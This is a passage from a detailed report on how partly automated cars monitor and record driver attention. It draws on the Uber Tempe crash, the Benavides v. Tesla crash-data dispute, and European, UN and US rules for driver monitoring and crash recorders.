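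The car depended almost completely on its operator. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms and give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

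Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking system during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

Vasquez was better prepared than most owners of partly automated cars. Uber's three-week training included dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and she had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. The company also banned operators from using phones. Her case shows that training, rules and the risk of losing a job don't guarantee supervision, though it can't show how often paid operators look away.

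### What the camera recorded

The car was on public roads for almost 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB found that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time.

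She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, seven times for at least 3 seconds. The final look began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5, which left her about 1 second to react. Police put that time at half a second (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*). She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

When she looked up, the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg and needed about 20 metres to stop, even if she had braked instantly. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, depending on whether the operator noticed Herzberg before or after the end of a bend. The lower figure is probably too strict. The agency appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second braking time from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only half as much ground as one at constant speed. At the end of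 the bend, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph (19.7 metres per second). An attentive operator would therefore have had

(74 − 21) / 19.7 ≈ 2.7 seconds

to notice Herzberg and start braking.

### What the video added

The car's other data included how the software had classified Herzberg, every change in speed and every touch of the operator's tablet. But they showed only that Vasquez did nothing until it was too late. That was consistent with her looking away, but also with her seeing Herzberg and expecting the car to brake, as some drivers did on Volvo's test track. For most of the time in which she could have prevented the crash, the video ruled out the second explanation.

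The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash, but the video showed her looking towards the console below it, and the tablet's log recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

The video could not show what the operator was looking at, because her phone was out of the camera's view. Records from her streaming account showed that a television programme had been streaming throughout the trip. She could have been only listening, but her repeated looks towards the phone make it very likely that she was watching. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that she had spent 34 percent of the time looking at her phone, though the agency had measured how long she looked towards it.

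The camera may also not have captured the area where the operator was supposed to hover her hands over the wheel. Courthouse News reports that her hands could not be seen in the recordings, either because the camera didn't cover them or because she was not holding them over the wheel. The NTSB suggested that regular review could have checked whether operators followed the hovering rule, but this would work only if the camera captured hands in that position.

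The video of the road could easily have misled investigators in Vasquez's favour. NTSB investigators at the scene found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. When police drove the same car towards a stand-in at the same time of night, the officer at the wheel could see the stand-in from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how early an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg.

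### Cameras without reviewers

Uber had a policy of checking footage at random, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. But the company told the NTSB that such checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

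In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules called for dismissal. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so the share of checks that found one cannot be calculated.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car also carried a second operator, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this task and removed the second operator, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including GM's Cruise, used two operators. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of safety and gave the remaining operator more to do. It probably weakened video review too, because the checks mostly depended on reports, and an operator working alone had no colleague in the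 car to make one.

### From explaining a crash to preventing one

Investigators could explain Herzberg's death well from the recordings, but the recordings could have helped prevent it only if someone had used them before the crash. An automatic alert can work within seconds, and a manager who reviews recordings can find a dangerous habit over weeks.

The timing of an alert would have been critical. Under Euro NCAP's 3-second limit, it would have sounded about 3 seconds before impact. If Vasquez had taken 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked as hard as the car could, she would have had about 28 metres to stop and needed about 21. Responding about a third of a second later would have used up that margin, and the estimate assumes that she would have recognised the danger as soon as she looked up. Under Ford's 5-second limit, the alert would have sounded about 1 second before impact, just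 as she was looking up anyway.

Review would have had months to work, but it takes staff time. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* gives enough figures for a rough estimate. Vasquez drove for 234 hours in the 33 weeks between the end of her training and the crash, or about 7 hours a week. If she was typical of Uber's 254 operators in Tempe, together they drove

254 × 7 ≈ 1,800 hours a week

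Watching all of the video at normal speed would have taken about 45 full-time reviewers, and the site had 16 supervisors. If all 40 cars had run throughout the site's operating hours, they would have recorded about 6,300 hours of video a week, which would have taken 158 reviewers to watch. Playing the video at four times normal speed would have cut the number of reviewers to about 11 in the first case and 39 in the second.

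Reviewing all the video at normal speed takes an hour of work for every hour of driving. A second operator in the car takes the same amount of time and can also warn the driver. Reviewers would be doing a version of Mackworth's task, watching for hours for something that may happen only rarely.

Sampling is much cheaper. A random five-minute clip of each operator every week comes to about 21 hours of video, or 80 minutes per supervisor. Suppose an operator is habitually distracted on a share q of drives, and that a clip from any such drive reveals it. The chance of finding the operator within n weeks is then

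1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of drives with distraction | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 20 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | More than 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |

Vasquez had been a solo operator for about 20 weeks. Almost any five-minute clip from her last drive would probably have revealed the problem. The NTSB's analysis covers only that drive, so it is unclear how often she had behaved this way before. If she had done so on even a fifth of her drives, weekly clips would almost certainly have caught it over those 20 weeks. Sampling is much less useful for finding an operator who is usually careful but is careless on one night.

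Random review might also deter operators from using their phones. Operators had to check that the dash cameras worked before each trip, so Vasquez presumably knew that Uber was filming her. But filming does little to deter operators if they learn that nobody watches the footage.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second braking delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

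When the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Supervisors no longer had to search through hours of ordinary driving, but they saw only what the software flagged. A 3-second rule would have flagged only seven of Vasquez's last 23 looks down, although a single flag could have been enough to make a supervisor watch more. The NTSB said the second operator and the new monitoring began to address the failures in oversight.

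### Who was held responsible

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

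In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking, arguing that 72 routine laps had made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so the agency should not have named the supervisor as the cause and Uber as only a contributor. He is right that Uber relied on a person to do something people do badly. But a decline in vigilance doesn't fully explain Vasquez's behaviour, because she had put the phone in the console before the drive and looked towards it several times before reaching a public road. Uber could easily have discovered such behaviour, so its failure to look is also hard to excuse.

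The criminal case concerned only the operator. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", and in March 2019 prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). That was eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's oversight. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

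Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much Uber's failure to supervise her should affect her guilt.

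## Benavides v. Tesla and access to the data after a crash

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Much of the dispute in the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, was about data. The car sent Tesla its most detailed record of the crash almost immediately, but the victims' lawyers did not get it for five and a half years.

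On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

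### One hand on the wheel

In the earlier Tesla crashes, investigators had to work out what the driver had been doing. McGee admitted that he had been feeling around for his phone, so in his case the steering record can be compared with known behaviour, which is rarely possible. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) wrote that the car had detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. He was holding the wheel with one hand and searching with the other, so the reading was probably correct, but it did not show where he was looking.

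Tesla argued that by keeping his hands on the wheel, McGee had signaled to the system that he was in control. That is a fair description of how the system worked, but the plaintiffs objected to its treating hands on the wheel as a sign of control.

In the last 75 seconds, the car gave him four visual warnings and an audible alert to put his hands on the wheel. One of the warnings was that cruise control would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator. He had been overriding cruise control for at least 20 seconds, so Tesla argued that he was driving the car himself. Autopilot had also locked him out on earlier occasions for not keeping his hands on the wheel. The IIHS study showed that a single lockout is weak evidence that a driver had let go of the wheel, but the plaintiffs could point to a pattern of lockouts.

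### How the snapshot went missing

After a crash, a Tesla's computer compiles data into a package the company calls a snapshot and sends it to Tesla wirelessly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's servers normally unpack the files and index them by one number for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip. Tesla can then produce an "augmented video" showing what the software was detecting and planning.

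The car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek (2025), whose account of the trial evidence is very hostile to Tesla. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the server confirmed receipt of the snapshot and the car marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice for Teslas and saves storage, but it meant that Tesla had the only copy anyone could easily retrieve.

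About two months later, the police investigator, Corporal David Riso, took the car's media computer and Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on could have destroyed the snapshot, because the computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, when it powers up.

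The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for crash data in May 2023. Tesla found diagnostic logs and video from the forward-facing cameras, but searches for the two index numbers turned up no snapshot, and it concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the police. That October, a hacker known as greentheonly examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents at a Starbucks near Miami airport. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot within minutes of starting. Tesla later acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

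It is still unclear why Tesla had not found it. An Autopilot engineer and manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. If someone had removed the index entry but left the files in place, that would explain both the deletion and the failed search, but it would not show whether anyone meant to hide the files.

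The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it, or at least by treating Autopilot as defective without further proof. She declined because she did not find "sufficient evidence" that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. Tesla says in its motion that the court found "no coverup", which is stronger than finding that intent had not been proved.

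### What the car had detected

Both sides used the recovered data at trial. The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path through the spot where the couple stood. The plaintiffs said the car's logs would show its radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away.

At 62 mph, those distances correspond to 1.9, 1.3 and 3.8 seconds. With the reaction time and braking that the NTSB assumed for San Antonio, a driver would need about 265 feet to stop. A warning at 350 feet could have prevented the crash if McGee had responded. A warning at 170 feet would have come too late for him to stop, although the car could have stopped in about 128 feet if it had braked by itself immediately.

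But a radar echo at 350 feet doesn't mean that the software had recognised a parked car by then, since road signs reflect radar too. The car did not act even when the software recognised the SUV. Tesla explained that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data to develop future features and could not brake or steer. It also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have braked for an object outside its lane while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Someone who watched the video without knowing about shadow mode could easily conclude that Autopilot had detected the couple and driven on.

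Smith told the jury the data was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said the data showed that the car had failed to warn McGee the road was ending. Both claims can be true, and the jury's division of fault is consistent with both.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury awarded Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo about $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owes 33 percent, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla:

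Tesla's share: 0.33 × 129 + 200 ≈ $243 million

Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the verdict as $329 million because it includes McGee's share of the compensation. He had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The plaintiffs had argued that Autopilot was defective in three ways: it worked on roads it was not designed for, it monitored drivers through the steering wheel instead of a camera, and its emergency braking did not respond to hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In its motion, Tesla complains that nobody can tell which of these theories the jury accepted. If Tesla is right, the verdict can't be cited as a finding that steering-wheel monitoring was defective.

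On monitoring, Tesla replied that only four cars at the time used driver-facing cameras and that it had followed the best industry practice. Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the car was made. But in 2017 the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find something better than common practice at the time.

Tesla also called it speculation that a camera would have made McGee look up, which is a reasonable objection because he had already received several alerts. The alert might also have come too late. With a 3-second limit on looking away, the car would have travelled about 83 metres before the alert and another 81 metres while he reacted and braked. He could have stopped in time only if he had looked down at least six seconds before reaching the SUV.

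Observers disagree about how much the missing data influenced the jury. Bloom ruled that the missing data was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla's "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Mary Cummings, one of their experts, later told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Koopman, a commentator interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), instead pointed to Tesla's aggressive marketing and safety claims, though he had not yet been able to read the trial transcripts.

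Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and its supporters filed briefs in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a company for offering one safety technology without adding several more. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects only to the punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

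Tesla says this cap is calculated from its own share of the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. If the cap were calculated from the full $129 million, the $200 million award would be well within it. The appeal still appears to be pending as of December 2026.

### Who holds the record

Tesla, the defendant, held the snapshot, the software that normally turns a snapshot into a video, and the knowledge of what each field meant. By Tesla's account, a magistrate judge had directed it to give the plaintiffs a glossary with the log data. Without one, an outsider may not know what counts as "hands detected", or whether a detection could affect the brakes. Ford's data posed a similar problem in San Antonio and Philadelphia, where reading one module required a special tool from the camera's supplier.

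A company that holds the crash data can also choose which part to publish first. Days after the 2018 Mountain View crash, Tesla announced that the driver, who had died, did not have his hands on the wheel (Fortune, 2018). The NTSB later reported that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for more than half of the last minute before the crash.

If Smith was right that the snapshot helped Tesla, Tesla had good reason to want someone else to hold a copy, because a jury can't easily tell a company that can't find a favourable record from one that is hiding a damaging one.

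### Access, formats and preservation

The most direct remedy is to let investigators and courts read the data without the manufacturer's help. In this case they could do so only because a hacker knew how. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could no longer extract the data from a similar crash. Tesla may have good security reasons for this, since a thief could also use a tool that gives police access to a car's computer. Independent analysts can also make mistakes, for example by misunderstanding shadow mode. A neutral laboratory could reduce both risks by holding the decoding tools and working from a forensic copy while experts for both sides watch.

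Common formats would help outsiders interpret the data they get. The NTSB had called for a data standard for cars with automated systems, and NHTSA replied in February 2018 that it was working on one with industry groups, according to Fortune. Outsiders also need companies to hand over files in a usable form. In October 2025 a Florida judge sanctioned Tesla in a separate fatal-crash suit for repeatedly failing to produce test records and then supplying them in a form "virtually useless to the plaintiffs" (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*).

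A fixed format can become outdated. One written for the typical car of 2019 might have included steering torque but not gaze. Requiring manufacturers to publish their definitions would be more flexible. They could record what they liked, as long as they disclosed the thresholds, the sampling rate, the software version and which fields the car had acted on.

A preservation duty could require that a car keep its own copy of the data after a serious crash until someone other than the manufacturer had copied it. This would take more storage and keep sensitive data for longer, which may conflict with European limits on keeping monitoring data. Preservation also wouldn't be enough without access. Tesla's servers preserved the snapshot, but the plaintiffs couldn't use it while Tesla believed it didn't exist. A readable receipt listing each file the car had sent, and when, would have exposed the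 mistake in 2019. The Autopilot computer contained a confirmation of the upload, but nobody outside Tesla had read it.

### The driver's side

Drivers have reasons to distrust the manufacturer and anyone else who might get access to their data. A cabin camera can record their faces, their passengers and signs of illness or drinking. In April 2023 Reuters reported, citing former employees, that Tesla staff had shared customers' recordings with one another between 2019 and 2022, including a video of a naked man approaching a car. Most of the examples showed scenes outside the cars, but images from inside would need at least as much protection.

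Storing gaze zones and labels instead of images is less intrusive, but it makes errors harder to find. In the Philadelphia crash, the only hint of a phone was in the stored image. Keeping encrypted images from the few seconds around a crash would be a reasonable compromise, though they wouldn't show habits that develop over months.

Getting consent takes more than a touchscreen setting, because the owner who agrees to share data may not be the driver, and passengers may not know there is a camera. Giving the owner sole control over the data would also be unfair to victims. Benavides Leon's family needed data from a car owned by the man who had hit her, and an owner in another case might want to keep that data private.

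Insurers might want attention records to set prices. Reminders per mile may be a convenient measure, but in cars that monitor steering torque, insurers who used it would partly be charging drivers for holding the wheel lightly. Drivers who expected to pay for every warning would also have a reason to refuse to share data or to cover the camera.

In a criminal case, driver data can help or hurt the defendant, and a single record read alone can mislead prosecutors. In Tempe, video of the operator's face was strong evidence against her. McGee's steering record, read alone, would have made him look engaged until impact. A defendant therefore needs the same access to the raw data and its definitions as the prosecution, including when the manufacturer supplied the data and would benefit if the court blamed the driver.

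Lawmakers could reserve attention records for safety investigators and bar insurers, prosecutors and civil courts from using them. Drivers might then accept more recording. But if the snapshot in Benavides had included attention data, a complete ban would have kept it from the jury. It seems better to bar insurers but let courts order disclosure after a death or serious injury.

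## What the law requires cars to monitor and to record

Tesla decided what the car in the Benavides crash would record, and Ford decided what its cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia would keep. The law can limit this freedom by requiring cars to monitor their drivers or to keep records. The European Union now requires distraction monitoring in every new car, but its rules for crash recorders do not yet cover driver-monitoring warnings. The United States requires neither monitoring nor recording for partial automation, although carmakers there must report serious crashes they learn about.

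### Distraction warnings in Europe

The EU has required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, the NTSB reports. These systems track the driver's gaze and give warnings during both manual driving and partial automation. Draft technical rules from the Council of the European Union let the driver switch off either the warnings or the whole system, depending on which option the manufacturer offers, so a new car may not be monitoring its driver on a given trip.

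The European Union also requires most cars to have a system that warns drowsy drivers. These systems judge alertness indirectly, for example from steering patterns, so like Ford's drowsiness feature, they are poorly suited to a car that steers itself.

### The UN rules for partial automation

Stricter rules apply to the automation itself. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs the forum that writes the technical rules the EU and many other countries use to approve new vehicle models for sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", which it treats as Level 2. Such a system may switch on only if it can monitor whether the driver is disengaged.

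The car has to check both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. Above 10 km/h, the original version of the regulation sets these time limits, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go:

| Latest time for each step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s or 20 s |
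| Instruction to take over the steering | 13 s | Not required |
| Car starts bringing itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 s or 30 s |

A car at 130 km/h travels about 650 metres in 18 seconds. Ford's timing in the 2024 crashes, with a first alert after 5 seconds and a chime no more than 3 seconds later, would have exactly met the first two limits for eyes off the road. Tesla's timing in Culver City, where the first hands-off warning could take ten minutes, would have far exceeded the limits for hands off the wheel.

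To count as engaged again, the driver must look back at a relevant area for at least 200 milliseconds, which is how long the San Antonio driver's last glance at the road lasted. To partly prevent drivers from relying on such brief glances, the regulation says manufacturers must account for repeated short looks away, for instance by requiring a longer look ahead before treating the driver as engaged. Ford's timer did not do this and would presumably have failed the requirement. But UNECE sets no threshold for repeated glances, so two approved cars could still label the same driver differently.

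The regulation defines disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan and intervene safely. Under a literal reading, a driver who stares ahead while thinking about something else is not disengaged unless the system determines that he is. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The definition is reasonable for engineers, who need to know when a warning must sound, but it could do harm in court, where a lawyer could present the absence of a warning as proof that the driver was engaged.

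### Taking the hands off the wheel

UNECE soon relaxed the rule on keeping hands on the wheel. According to the United Nations (2025), amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 allow cars to skip hands-on requests and to start manoeuvres themselves. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the changes in *UN R171* (2024). A second set of amendments followed in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

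The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit, had objected to the second set in January. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) explains that cars may overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and with hands on the wheel elsewhere. The main safeguard is that the driver must stay visually engaged, but ETSC argues that looking towards the road does not guarantee readiness. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the improved monitoring but worried that the changes bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

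The Volvo track experiment supports ETSC's position on gaze, since most of the drivers who crashed had been watching the road. It gives less support to keeping the hands-on rule, because seven of the nine who crashed in the hands-on groups were holding the wheel. The better argument for checking hands is that a hands-free car relies entirely on its camera to monitor the driver. In Philadelphia, Ford's camera could not distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and no second check was running. Even so, an April 2026 proposal would extend hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026)).

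### What European crash recorders keep

Every new car and van sold in the EU has needed an event data recorder since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) first applied to new models two years earlier, and its technical requirements come from UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). The recorder saves data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or similar restraint fires.

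That trigger suits collisions between cars, but a pedestrian is too light to set it off. Suppose a 2,000 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 60 km/h and the two then move together. The car's speed falls by

60 × 80 / (2,000 + 80) ≈ 2.3 km/h

A crash like the one in Tempe might therefore leave no record. The regulation also requires the recorder to save data when a pedestrian-protection device, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates, but only some cars have such a device.

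The NTSB cites Europe as an example for American regulators. It writes that EU recorders must store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems, and that this "would effectively also capture" Level 2 data. That probably overstates the requirement. In June 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the United Kingdom and two industry groups drafted amendments that would add the status of driver assistance and its driver-monitoring warnings to the list of data (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026)). They would have little reason to add these if recorders already had to store them. An investigator might infer from the state of the cruise control and lane steering that partial automation was on, but not whether the car had warned the driver.

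A related proposal would have recorders keep distraction and driver-monitoring warnings from the last 240 seconds before a crash, and drowsiness warnings from the last 600 seconds, a big improvement on a few seconds (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*). But the manufacturer's rule determines when a warning is issued, and the summaries of the proposals don't mention the gaze data behind it. The drafters had not settled whether the new rules should become binding in 2029 or 2031, and governments and industry still disagreed about how often recorders should sample the data.

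UNECE also requires recorders to leave out the driver's identity, the location, the date and time, audio and video. The Commission's rules forbid supplying the data together with anything that links it to a person, because the recorder exists for road safety research. These limits protect privacy less than they seem to, since police who remove a recorder from a wrecked car know whose car it was. They also hinder investigators. In San Antonio, the NTSB reconstructed the last half-minute by aligning the clocks of two records, which it could not have done if one of them had no date or time.

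The European Commission did better on access to the data. Anyone with the right tool can read the recorder through a standard port, and manufacturers must explain how to retrieve and interpret the data to the approving authority and, if the authority asks, to toolmakers. A similar rule in the United States would have helped the plaintiffs in Benavides only if it covered the snapshot and not just the basic recorder.

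Deciding what to record is easier for Level 3 cars than for Level 2 cars. An automated lane-keeping system under UN Regulation 157 performs the driving task instead of the driver while it is on, according to Lexploria's copy of the text. After a crash, investigators first need to know who was driving, and they could usually tell from a few timed entries for switching on, switching off and takeover requests. In a Level 2 car the human is legally driving throughout, so investigators could learn very little about supervision from the same entries.

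### Reporting to the authorities in Europe

Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to tell the authority that approved the car about any crash they learn of that left someone needing medical help or set off an airbag, if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. Once a year, they must report how far the cars drove with the system active and how often a car stopped itself because the driver did not respond.

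The distance lets an authority calculate a rate, but manufacturers don't have to report how many warnings the cars gave. In the IIHS and MIT study of Tesla drivers, only 0.4 percent of reminders escalated to a lockout. An authority that saw only the lockouts would learn almost nothing about drivers who let the car prompt them every few miles.

Manufacturers have to report these crashes to the authority that approved the car. That authority has to tell other approval authorities only if the manufacturer must fix something. ETSC complains that Europe is "driving blind" because it has no central agency to monitor the crashes, which is a little unfair given the reporting requirement.

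### The United States

No federal rule requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver or to record that the automation was on. Federal law doesn't require an event data recorder either, and only specifies what one must store if the manufacturer installs it. In December 2024, NHTSA amended that rule to extend the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raise the sampling rate from twice a second to ten times. A recorder will therefore hold about twenty times as many readings of speed and braking. NHTSA had also planned to start work on adding data about partial automation, but it dropped the plan from its agenda in 2025.

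What the United States has is a crash-reporting order. Since July 2021, manufacturers have had to tell NHTSA about a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital,
- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or
- set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow.

NHTSA publishes most of the information. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total. No other carmaker had filed more than 99, and Ford had filed 35.

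These numbers are a poor guide to which cars are dangerous. The order covers only crashes that a manufacturer knows about. Telematics, the data that cars transmit to the manufacturer, was the source of 83 percent of Tesla's reports. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum.

The NTSB's percentages allow a rough correction. If Tesla's reports were 85 percent of the total, there were about 2,870 in all, of which other companies filed about 430. Telematics was the source of 74 percent of all reports, and Tesla filed 95 percent of those, which leaves about 106 telematics reports from everyone else. Without telematics, the totals would be

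Tesla: 2,439 × 0.17 ≈ 415

others: 430 − 106 ≈ 324

Tesla's share: 415 / (415 + 324) ≈ 56%

So Tesla's share falls from 85 percent to a little over half. This correction is probably too large, because Tesla would have heard about some of these crashes anyway from owners or the news. The rest of the gap could come from Tesla owners using the automation more, the automation being worse, or both. The counts can't be used to separate these explanations, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far the cars drove with the system on.

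The order also discourages companies from investing in crash detection, because a company that detects more of its own crashes has a longer public list of them and looks less safe than a company that detects fewer.

### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made three new recommendations to NHTSA about Level 2 cars:

- H-26-2 would require new cars to notify their manufacturer of any crash that falls under the reporting order. This would largely remove the incentive not to know.
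- H-26-3 would require event data recorders to store whether the automation was available and engaged, whether it refused to switch on, what alerts it gave and whether any of its systems had faults.
- H-26-4 would require driver monitoring with the same three improvements that the NTSB asked Ford to make, including warnings about accumulated short glances.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that the government define what data cars with automation should record and that NHTSA set a standard format for reporting it. The NTSB has now closed those recommendations and classified the response as unacceptable. Its new recommendations omit a useful requirement from 2017, that manufacturers report the miles driven with automation on.

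The NTSB had wanted NHTSA to develop driver monitoring standards with SAE International. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could write the standards alone. It presented early results from its research that November. The April letter asked for a response within 90 days, or by mid-July. It is unclear whether NHTSA responded.

H-26-3 calls for alerts but not gaze data, and it doesn't specify how long a period the alerts should cover. The table compares what different recorders would have kept from three of the crashes if each had stored only warnings to the driver.

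| Period stored | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Culver City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20 seconds, as in the amended US rule | The alert at 8 s | Nothing | Nothing |
| 240 seconds, as in the UN proposal | The alerts at 29 s and 8 s | The alert at 26 s | Probably nothing |

Even a four-minute record would probably have been too short in Culver City, where the car gave no warning in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the crash. In San Antonio, any record limited to warnings would have left out the driver's glances at the screen in the last five seconds, which were the best evidence in the case.

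### Whether to require it

The NTSB argues for a mandate mainly because, without one, investigators get different data from every manufacturer, and sometimes none. Regulators have the same trouble comparing systems. The NTSB notes that Consumer Reports and IIHS, which both rate partial automation, reached different conclusions about some of the same cars.

Cost is a weak objection as far as storage goes. Suppose a recorder kept the gaze zone, the attention label, the confidence rating and the alert status as one byte each, ten times a second for 240 seconds:

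4 × 10 × 240 = 9,600 bytes

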